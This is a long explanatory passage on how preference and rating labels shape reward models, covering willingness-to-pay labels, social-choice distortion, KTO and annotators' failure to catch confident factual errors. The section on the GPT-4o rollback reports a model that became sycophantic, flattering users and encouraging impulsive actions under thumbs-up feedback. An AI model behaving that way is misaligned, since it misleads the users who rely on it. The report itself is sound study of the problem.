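The proof assumes that annotators never choose the worse answer. Real annotators sometimes do, and how often they do can show how far apart two answers are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the answers, while comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal the distances between them. With that noise, a gain worth 0.2 would win 55% of comparisons and a gain worth 2 would win 88%, so the hospital's labels would differ from the agency's.

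Labels without such mistakes can still give too little information, even within one task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that ranking outcomes isn't enough to determine whether a risky action is worth taking.

In practice, it is difficult to infer the size of a preference from how often labelers choose the worse answer. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. Even under those conditions, no realistic dataset could distinguish a gap of 20 from a gap of 100. The worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons at a gap of 10, and about once in 485 million at a gap of 20.

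The noise must also have the same distribution on every prompt, which economists call the Fechnerian assumption. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that choices reveal nothing about preferences without some assumption about noise, and that choices alone can't show whether the assumption is right.

The assumption fails when some differences are easier to notice than others. Suppose 98% of annotators prefer an answer with a corrected spelling mistake, but only 55% prefer one with a corrected dose, because most can't tell which dose is right. The Bradley-Terry model gives the spelling correction a reward gap of 3.89 and the dose correction a gap of 0.20, as if spelling mattered 19 times as much. Whitfill and Slocum describe a case in which annotators notice both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. Fixing either one wins nearly every comparison,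 so the model treats the two fixes as equally important.

Uneven noise can also hide which answer is better. Suppose an annotator judges answer A better by 1 unit 70% of the time and answer B better by 10 units the other 30%. A wins 70% of the comparisons, although B is better by 2.3 units on average.

The proof can also apply to grades. The hospital and the agency could agree on how large each improvement is for its own prompt and still disagree about which prompt matters more. If annotators call a letter "much better" because it is a big improvement for a letter, and say the same of a corrected dose, the labels are again identical. Grades help only if "much better" stands for roughly the same value on every prompt.

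The top grade also limits how much a single preference can count. If "slightly better" has a weight of 1 and "much better" has a weight of 3, correcting a medical error counts for more than two small improvements in style, by 3 to 2. But it counts for less than four such improvements, even though its true value is 100 and their combined value is 0.8.

The problem is that each prompt has a different unit. The missing zero point on each prompt doesn't change any decision, because it shifts every model's total equally.

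A binary question can supply a common unit if it compares improvements to answers on different prompts. For example, an annotator could say whether correcting the dose matters more than improving the letter, and the hospital and the agency would answer differently. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't cover such questions, because it concerns comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

Choices between gambles can show how strong a preference is as well as its direction. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed improvement to the letter and a 1-in-500 chance of correcting the dose, then correcting the dose is worth 500 times as much to them. Skalse and colleagues draw on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that consistent choices between gambles determine the value of every outcome, up to the choice of unit and zero point. Whitfill and Slocum suggest gambles as a topic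 for future work.

### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum's own remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. This willingness to pay, w, becomes the target for the reward gap:

loss = (gap − w)²

If an annotator would pay $5 for the correct dose and 10 cents for the better letter, training aims for gaps of 5 and 0.1. When both gaps are 1, the dose label widens its gap with a pull of 8, and the letter label narrows its gap with a pull of 1.8. A single label's pull never exceeds 1 in the plain Bradley-Terry loss, but it has no limit when dollar amounts set the target gaps, so one figure of $100 entered by mistake could outweigh many correct labels.

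The developer then trains the assistant to earn the highest average reward. Whitfill and Slocum also give a version for DPO, cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO), which applies the squared error to DPO's own scores. They prove that their reward-model method always finds the preferred model if the labels cover every prompt and every pair of answers. They assume that each price is exactly what the improvement is worth to the developer, and that an extra dollar is worth the same however much a person has already spent.

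Some researchers measure the strength of a preference in money because $5 is five times $1, whereas an answer rated 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) examines a related measure, the compensation a person would accept for switching to the other option, and finds that it depends on people understanding the question perfectly. When the compensation is in money, the results also depend on how the value of money changes as a person gets more of it. Small amounts are the most likely to be ranked in the wrong order.

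Some people also name large sums more freely than others. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each annotator's figures by that annotator's standard deviation. This works if everyone judges a similar mix of prompts. If one annotator judged mostly medical questions and another mostly cover letters, the adjustment would make a typical improvement to a medical answer look as valuable as a typical improvement to a cover letter, which is the problem the prices were meant to solve.

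The team used this approach to build CardinalPrefs, a public dataset of more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, stated the most they would happily spend to get the better answer. For part of the dataset, they instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They reported that adding a figure made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer. Only one annotator judged each training pair. On a small separate set, agreement between annotators was about 67%.

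The annotators stated what they would pay but never actually paid it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that stated and real payments usually don't differ greatly. But an annotator who puts a price on a correct dose isn't going to take the drug, so the harm from a wrong dose is hypothetical too. The annotators earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for agreeing with one another, and the bonuses gave them a reason to guess what others would say.

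In two labels that the team picked at random, an annotator put a price of 6.34 on replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures, and 0.13 on getting a more formal explanation of "nuclear family". Whitfill and Slocum describe both explanations of the term as accurate, but the preferred one derives it from the structure of the atom. That is doubtful, because "nucleus" meant a kernel or core long before physicists applied it to atoms. The label may therefore reward a false statement, though at a low price.

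The team also tested whether the prices contain real information. A model trained on them predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on winners. This is weak evidence, because training on squared error would reduce the error even if the prices were random. The model would learn to predict values near the average, while plain DPO can produce much larger gaps.

Whitfill and Slocum also found that the prices cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model describes how judgements of one pair vary, not how gaps are spread across thousands of different pairs.

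### Results with willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum first tested whether prices lead to a better choice of model in a setting small enough for annotators to judge the models directly. Two models differed on three prompts. Annotators picked the better answer to each prompt and put a price on the difference, then chose the model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each adjusted only the share of each model in a mixture of the two. A method succeeded if it gave a larger share to the model the annotator preferred.

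When there is only one number to adjust, DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, while CDPO favours the model with the higher total price.

| Method | All 401 cases | 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| CDPO | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| DPO | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The right-hand column adds up to more than 100% because both methods count as right when an annotator has no overall preference. The percentages imply 12 such cases, 32 where only CDPO was right, and four where only DPO was. Counting wins was therefore enough in most cases, but when the prices gave a different result, they were usually right.

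The same annotators set the prices and gave the overall preferences, so the experiment partly tests whether people agree with their own figures. The team also piloted several versions of the set-up and expanded the one that looked promising, which could exaggerate the advantage.

In the second experiment, a reward model tuned on CardinalPrefs replaced the annotators and scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. DPO used only the winner of each pair, while CDPO used the difference in scores. The team trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, by each method, and a reward model scored the results. CDPO's average improvement over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's. CDPO also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. On 1,000 validation pairs, the methods did about equally well when the difference in scores was small,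 and CDPO did better when it was large.

This design favours CDPO, which trained on exact values of the quantity the experiment measured. The simulated annotator also never made a mistake, so DPO could not infer the strength of a preference from how often the annotator chose each option. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options.

In the third experiment, the team used the same training recipe with the human labels from CardinalPrefs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style. The first five rows show how often each trained model ranked a new pair the same way the annotator had.

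| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Style differences only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on substantive differences and worse on style, as the argument predicts. But on substantive differences, both methods ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, CDPO won 55% more often than the other method, or about two more wins per 100 comparisons.

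Whitfill and Slocum give no sample sizes or error bars for these results. The style figures match six and five correct out of nine, or the same fractions of a larger set. The substantive figures require at least 125 pairs, and with exactly 125, the methods would differ by three pairs.

The results also change sharply with β, the constant in DPO's score. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65.0% of all pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%, while at 0.25 both ranked 34.0% correctly. CDPO scored higher than DPO on the price-weighted measure at all three settings, which is some evidence of a real effect. Changes this large suggest either a small test set or unstable training.

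The instructions to Claude counted differences in factual accuracy, completeness, reasoning, following instructions and general helpfulness as "substantive". An answer that listed more data structures could therefore differ substantively from another without correcting any error.

The paper's closest tests of factual quality are in its appendix. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CDPO scored 33.7% and DPO 33.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, CDPO scored 56.4% and DPO 56.7%. These results give no sign that pricing improvements made the assistant more truthful. Whitfill and Slocum expected little change, since preference training isn't meant to teach a model new facts.

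### What is lost when people differ

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns a single developer's preferences. When labels come from many people, binary comparisons can be insufficient even with one prompt and two answers. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that two populations can produce the same win rate even though one benefits much more from an answer than the other does.

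Suppose answer A includes a warning that is vital for 10% of users and useless to everyone else. The other 90% slightly prefer a shorter answer, B. On a scale from 0 to 1, A is worth 1 to the minority, B is worth 0.022 to the majority, and each answer is worth nothing to the other group. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the differences in value multiplied by 10, each answer wins half the comparisons, even though the average value across all users is 0.10 for A and 0.02 for B. The win rate would also be 50% if every user were indifferent between the two answers.

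Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any assistant could achieve to the average utility a training method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means users may get as little as a fifth of the benefit they could have had.

Their proof resembles the example above, with many answers like B and only one like A. Every answer wins half its comparisons, so a method can find A only by luck. If each person contributes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

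(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

Here k, which is 10 in the example, multiplies the differences in utility and measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. At a k of 1, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. At a k of 10, the same choice is almost certain and the limit is 5.0. More reliable annotators make the worst case worse because a stronger preference can hardly raise the win rate once a choice is nearly certain.

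Standard RLHF does worse than the limit. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, a reward model ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn competitor. Gölz and colleagues show that this rule's distortion is at least about k when k is large. The distortion never exceeds the square of the limit, which is 25 when k is 10.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the loss grow exponentially with k. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons set one of two answers against a popular third. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order. This error matters because the starting model almost never gives the popular answer, and the penalty prevents the assistant from learning to give it. The assistant therefore ends up giving the worse of the other two.

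Nash learning from human feedback does better, with a worst-case distortion equal to the limit. Its guarantee also holds with the penalty in place.

The limits would be even worse if people never made mistakes. In classical voting theory, which assumes error-free choices, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even for rules that choose partly at random. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that RLHF has an extremely large space of options, so limits that grow with the number of options guarantee little about language models.

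Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then used ratings they had held back to measure average satisfaction. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got roughly 78% of the satisfaction the best single policy for that group would have given. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced the distortion to 1.08. Giving each group its favourite is more suitable for coffee than for questions like dose limits, where people who disagree can't all be right.

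A little more information from each person can reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also work.

Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is. Suppose 70% of people choose A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A is also better on average if the people who choose B don't decide much faster. The proof requires that, at every moment, the share of B's supporters who have decided is no more than 7/3 of the share of A's supporters who have. A minority that decides faster than this may care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates average utility from choices and response times together, using a model in which evidence builds up until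 a person decides. But Kaufmann and colleagues found that real annotators' response times were a poor signal of preference strength.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a different way to fit ordinary comparisons. The method recovers the correct order of average utilities if the differences between users are symmetric. The vital warning example doesn't meet that condition, because a few people have a great deal at stake and everyone else has very little.

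All these methods take people's valuations as the standard, so they can't correct for errors that annotators miss. For example, 70% of annotators might miss a wrong dose in a polished answer and be willing to pay $2 for that answer, while the other 30% catch the error and would pay $4 to avoid it. Averaged over all annotators, the dangerous answer would still be valued 20 cents higher than the alternative.

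## Rating one answer at a time

A rating scores one answer, while a graded preference scores the difference between two. Only ratings can therefore show that both answers are bad.

A single rating usually covers several qualities at once. In an example scale from Lambert, 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful", 4 means correct, clear and useful, and 3 means acceptable but nothing special. An accurate but clumsy answer and a well-written one with a wrong date could both get a 3. The scale also has a lowest rating, so an annotator who gives a 1 to an answer recommending twice the safe dose of paracetamol can't give a lower rating to one recommending three times the safe dose.

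### Regression reward models

To train a reward model on ratings, developers usually have it predict the rating and penalise the squared error:

loss = (score − rating)²

Suppose the model gives the polished, dangerous answer A a score of 4, and an annotator who catches the error gives it a 1. The squared-error loss is 9, and its gradient with respect to the score is 6, so training lowers the score. If answer B is dangerous too and also gets a 1, training lowers both scores, which a comparison between A and B can't do.

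A regression model's scores keep the meaning of the rating scale. Wang and colleagues trained one on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, so a score near 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt. The scores of their strongest Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench and had no fixed meaning. A developer can therefore use a regression model to discard every answer below a fixed score. But the model predicts annotators' ratings, so a false answer that they usually rate highly will also get a high score.

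When annotators disagree, squared error pulls the score towards their average rating. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators miss the wrong dose in A and rate A 5 and B 4, while the other 30 catch it and rate A 1 and B 4. The averages are 3.8 for A and 4.0 for B, so B, the correct answer, scores higher, although A would win a comparison by 70 votes to 30. If the 70 had rated B just one point lower, its average would be 3.3 and A would score higher. Averaging also treats a drop from 5 to 4 as equal to a drop from 2 to 1.

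Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used a variant that keeps predictions within the scale. They converted ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 and passed the model's score through the logistic function:

loss = (1 / (1 + e^(−score)) − converted rating)²

The logistic curve is almost flat at both ends. If an annotator gives the lowest rating to an answer with a score of 0, the gradient is 0.25, but if the score is 5, the gradient is only 0.013. Training is therefore slowest to correct the bad answers that the model rates most highly. With plain squared error, the gradient grows with the size of the mistake.

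### How often ratings and comparisons agree

People sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher number. Ghafouri and colleagues trace these "preference reversals" to a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic and treat them as evidence that people construct some preferences while answering.

Bansal and colleagues looked for the same thing in judgements of 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers pooled three people's judgements of each item, then converted each pair's ratings into a winner or a tie.

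| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: A wins | Comparison: B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: A higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: B higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs. If they had been unrelated but had produced the same shares of wins and ties, they would have agreed on about 33%.

Most of the disagreement involved ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Both produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, but the winners differed in about a third of those. Ties were likely in the ratings because about 80% of answers scored above 4. The researchers also rounded the pooled ratings to whole numbers, which adds more ties because averages of 5.6 and 6.4, for example, both become 6.

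People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the pooled choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, and scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1%, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. Two pooled verdicts should agree more often than one person agrees with a pool, so the format probably had some effect, but much less than the 40.6% figure suggests.

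Using an AI judge to test whether ratings match comparisons keeps the annotator the same. When GPT-3.5 rated and compared the same answers, its ratings and comparisons agreed on about 42% of 42,000 pairs. In a smaller test with GPT-4, they agreed on 50%.

Bansal and colleagues also asked people to rate both answers while viewing them together. These ratings implied a different result from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, although both used a 1-to-7 scale. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers at once. Ordinary disagreement between annotators could also account for much of the difference.

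### Which qualities each format rewards

Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that annotators rated denser answers higher but preferred more accurate ones when comparing answers. Two of their examples suggest the opposite.

In one example, the task was to explain what the *Age of Empires* video games are, using a supplied text. One answer summarised the text, and the other copied it until it reached the length limit. All three people who compared the answers chose the copy because it contained more information. The raters gave the copy 4 and the summary 5, and one objected that the copy "simply copies the input". In the other example, two of three people preferred a long riddle about peeling an orange to a shorter one. The raters gave the long riddle 2 and the short one 4, mainly because the long one broke more of the instructions.

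Two examples don't establish the opposite rule either. Across the wider data, chosen and rejected answers in the comparisons both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise with length. Length is only a rough measure of density, but these figures don't support the claim in the abstract.

The formats agreed when a fact was easy to check. When the question was who is Manchester United's all-time top scorer, one answer was Wayne Rooney and the other was "Sir. Ralph Chapman". All three people who compared the answers chose Rooney, and the pooled ratings were 7 for Rooney and 1 for Chapman. Only the ratings recorded the size of the difference.

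### Training and testing in the same format

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human ones. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People compared the selected answers with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

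| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Each format favoured the model trained on it, but the difference in the last column is only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The pattern was clearer with a different reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The ratings-trained version won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated answers, and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when GPT-3.5 compared them. The training labels also came from GPT-3.5, so this partly shows that a reward model can learn its judge's tendencies.

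The loss function doesn't seem to explain why each reward model does better when tested in the format of its own training labels. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings into winners and losers and trained both models with the same pairwise loss. A developer who tests assistants only by comparison may therefore conclude that comparisons make better training data, even though the assistant built from ratings would have scored higher if people had rated the answers.

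### When the same people rate and compare

Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences from the same annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference. The annotators saw two answers together and rated each on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They then graded how strongly they preferred one answer over the other, or indicated that neither was valid. The team left out an "equally good" option to make annotators look harder for differences.

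The guidelines ranked instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were supposed to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other wasn't. But a major difference in readability and formatting also qualified as "much better".

The preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. In 93.4% of strong preferences, the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points. Ratings and preferences were far more consistent here than in Bansal's results, and the design probably explains much of the gap. The annotators had just rated both answers when they chose between them, so they could simply prefer the one they had rated higher.

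The helpfulness ratings were equal for about 27% of pairs. In 45.5% of those, the annotators' combined label still favoured one answer, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that comparisons can capture finer differences. But chance could produce a similar figure, because the combined label uses only the three most similar grades. If annotators picked at random between the two "slightly better" options, the label would favour one answer a quarter of the time with three annotators and five-eighths of the time with four. With five annotators it would always favour one, since at least three of them must agree.

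The same selection raised the reported agreement between annotators. The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives the most weight to large disagreements. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Labels included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All preferences | 0.489 |
| Three most similar, without widely split pairs | 0.843 |
| Also without pairs averaging zero | 0.878 |

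Keeping the most similar labels increases agreement even if the labels are poor, so the 0.489 figure better indicates how much two annotators would agree on a new pair.

The best reward model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, almost the same as the 92.7 for the best one trained on weighted comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Their evidence supports this for ratings made with both answers in view, but annotators who see one answer at a time might give less useful ratings. Converting ratings into pairs gave relatively poor results in their early experiments.

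### Seeing one answer or two

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways, which separates the effect of seeing two answers from the effect of changing annotators. The translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two side by side, and said which of two was better and whether it was much better.

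Translators who checked one translation at a time often marked an error in one and missed the same error in another. Consistency on shared errors was 27% for Chinese-to-English translation and 45% for English-to-German. It rose to 68% and 79% when they saw the translations side by side. Two equally flawed answers can therefore get different scores when judged separately, because the annotator noticed the mistake in only one of them.

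Viewing translations together also helped the translators find more serious mistakes in meaning from Chinese to English, though there was no similar increase for English to German. The researchers reviewed 50 passages from one translation system and found that many of the accuracy errors marked in the side-by-side view had gone unmarked before. The paracetamol answers suggest one possible reason. An annotator who sees two different dose limits knows that at least one is wrong, but an annotator who sees a single confident answer has no such warning. Seeing both answers together wouldn't help if they gave the same wrong limit.

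Choosing the better translation brought less benefit. Translators' agreement was 0.24 in both language pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, barely above the 0.22 and 0.23 for marking errors separately. The choices matched the separate error marking for only about 55% of pairs of translations, even though the same people made both judgements. Timing may explain some of that difference, because the team collected the separate judgements in 2023 and the others in 2024.

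Seeing answers side by side may also draw attention to differences that don't matter. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested AI judges on answers with added features that the judges liked but that didn't improve quality. The additions reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of verdicts based on absolute scores. People may be less easily distracted, but comparing answers could make a confident tone as noticeable to them as a factual error, such as a wrong dose.

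The range of a rating scale has a smaller effect on how reliably people use it. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The reliability of their average score was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between their average and the average of six AI models varied more, at 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840.

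Questions about truth were harder to rate. On 25 items from TruthfulQA, the reliability of the students' average fell to 0.881 on the 0–5 scale, the lowest of the six sources of items. That implies about 0.38 for one student, compared with about 0.65 across all 150 items. Agreement with the AI models was only 0.565 on that scale and lower on the other two. Li and colleagues found that large disagreements between people and models often depended on a single detail, such as one factual claim.

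### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating with two values. Ordinary users supply these labels for free, but the rated answer usually has no other answer to pair it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which can train an assistant directly on such labels.

Like DPO, KTO measures how much training has changed the log-probability of an answer, written here as r. Instead of comparing r with the change for a rival answer, it uses a reference point, z, the average change for the answers the assistant now gives. With the default weights, the losses are:

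thumbs up: loss = 1 / (1 + e^(β(r − z)))

thumbs down: loss = 1 / (1 + e^(β(z − r)))

A thumbs-up therefore raises an answer's probability relative to the reference point, and a thumbs-down lowers it. The constant β controls how quickly the effect levels off. Ethayarajh's team named the method after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Sampling new answers is slow, so the team estimates z by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

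The pull is strongest when an answer is at the reference point and weakens as the answer moves away from it in either direction. If β(r − z) is 5 and the answer gets a thumbs-down, the pull is less than 3% of its maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because a label that strongly contradicts the model may be a mistake. They acknowledge that KTO could also fail to learn from difficult examples that it needs. One such example could be a pharmacist's thumbs-down on a dangerous answer that the assistant strongly favours.

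Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving thumbs-down labels more weight than thumbs-up labels for tasks such as avoiding toxic output. But if every thumbs-down gets the same weight, an answer that gives the wrong drug dose counts the same as a dull one. If people rate answers on a scale instead, developers could treat scores above a cutoff as thumbs up and the rest as thumbs down, then give extreme scores more weight.

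KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison using the same data, the model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the one trained with DPO scored 40.0%. Their MMLU scores were nearly equal, at 58.6% for KTO and 58.2% for DPO.

In these experiments, the researchers split preference pairs into single rated answers instead of collecting real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They labelled each preferred answer desirable and each rejected answer undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. If both answers in a pair gave a dangerous dose, the less dangerous one would still be labelled desirable.

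One test of whether KTO needs both answers to a prompt kept only one answer per prompt from a dataset called OpenAssistant. KTO then won 63.1% of comparisons against the dataset's reference answers, and DPO, trained on the full pairs, won 60.0%. The margins of error were nearly four points each, so the two were about level. This shows that an algorithm can learn from isolated yes-or-no labels, but these labels came from preference data, and users who press a button may judge differently from annotators who follow instructions.

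### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, whose training relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

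OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no test with the thumbs signal removed. It called its explanation an early assessment.

Before release, OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of feedback to check the model. In small trials with real users, it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results seemed positive. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users appeared to like it. Asking users to compare answers was evidently not enough to reveal the problem.

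A user's thumbs-up is also weak evidence that a factual answer is correct, because the person asking usually doesn't know the answer. Someone who asks how much paracetamol is safe may press thumbs-up on a clear, reassuring reply before finding out that the dose is wrong.

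## How far preference labels reflect factual errors

A preference label does not show whether the annotator noticed a factual error in the chosen answer. Annotators sometimes choose an answer despite a known mistake because the rest of it is more useful. They also accept false statements because the writer sounds expert.

### From an error to a label

A factual error lowers an answer's label only if the annotator notices it, gives it enough weight against the answer's other qualities, and uses a label format that can record that weight.

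Suppose 100 annotators compare the two paracetamol answers, the polished one (A) that gives twice the safe dose and the plain one (B) that gives the right dose. Thirty notice that A's dose is wrong, but six of them still choose A because it explains the side effects well and they assume users will read the packet. The 70 who don't notice the error also choose A, so A wins by 76 votes to 24. The table shows how the vote would change if one thing were different.

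| Change | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 24 |
| All 30 who notice the error choose B | 70 | 30 |
| All 100 notice the error, and a fifth still choose A | 20 | 80 |
| Annotators also grade their choice | 76 | 24 |

Grading doesn't change any votes, but it lets the 24 annotators who prefer B mark it "much better". If those labels have a weight of 3 and the other 76 annotators mark A "slightly better", with a weight of 1, B scores 72 and A, the dangerous answer, still scores higher with 76.

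Grades can also amplify an annotator's mistake. If the two answers give different limits, an annotator who trusts the more confident one may wrongly decide that B is incorrect and mark A "much better". A graded scale lets annotators record how much an error matters to them, but it doesn't help them find the error or judge its importance.

### Errors and overall scores

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much different errors lower a text's overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained each of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group scored the texts from 1 (very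 bad) to 5 (very good), using whatever criteria they thought important. Annotators saw two texts at a time but rated each one separately.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowers the score when the other errors stay the same. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misstating information from the request) lowered it much less. Four of the ten types had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest, so there was little evidence about them.

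People may mind factual errors more than this small effect suggests. The annotators who marked errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but those who gave scores weren't asked to check anything. Someone who gave a text a 5 may have missed an error that another person found. The estimate depends on both how often people notice factual errors and how much they mind them. Mistakes in the error labels would also make the effect look smaller than it is.

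Annotators agreed least about factual errors. On Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. AC1 can be fairly high when annotators mostly agree that there is no error. Two people who each marked about 16% of texts at random as containing errors would also score roughly 0.64, so this figure doesn't show that the annotators found the same mistakes.

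Hosking and colleagues also included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer, which affects how they judge each kind of error. Marking errors also influenced overall scores. Annotators who had marked errors gave overall scores that followed the marked errors more closely than the scores from annotators who hadn't.

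### Confident answers

In a second study, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

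| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In cautious answers, crowdworkers marked errors a little over half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers, less than a tenth as often.

The researchers' percentages correspond to only 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The study therefore doesn't establish that asking for an assertive tone makes a model less accurate. But crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, though the researchers' own checks gave no sign that those answers were more accurate.

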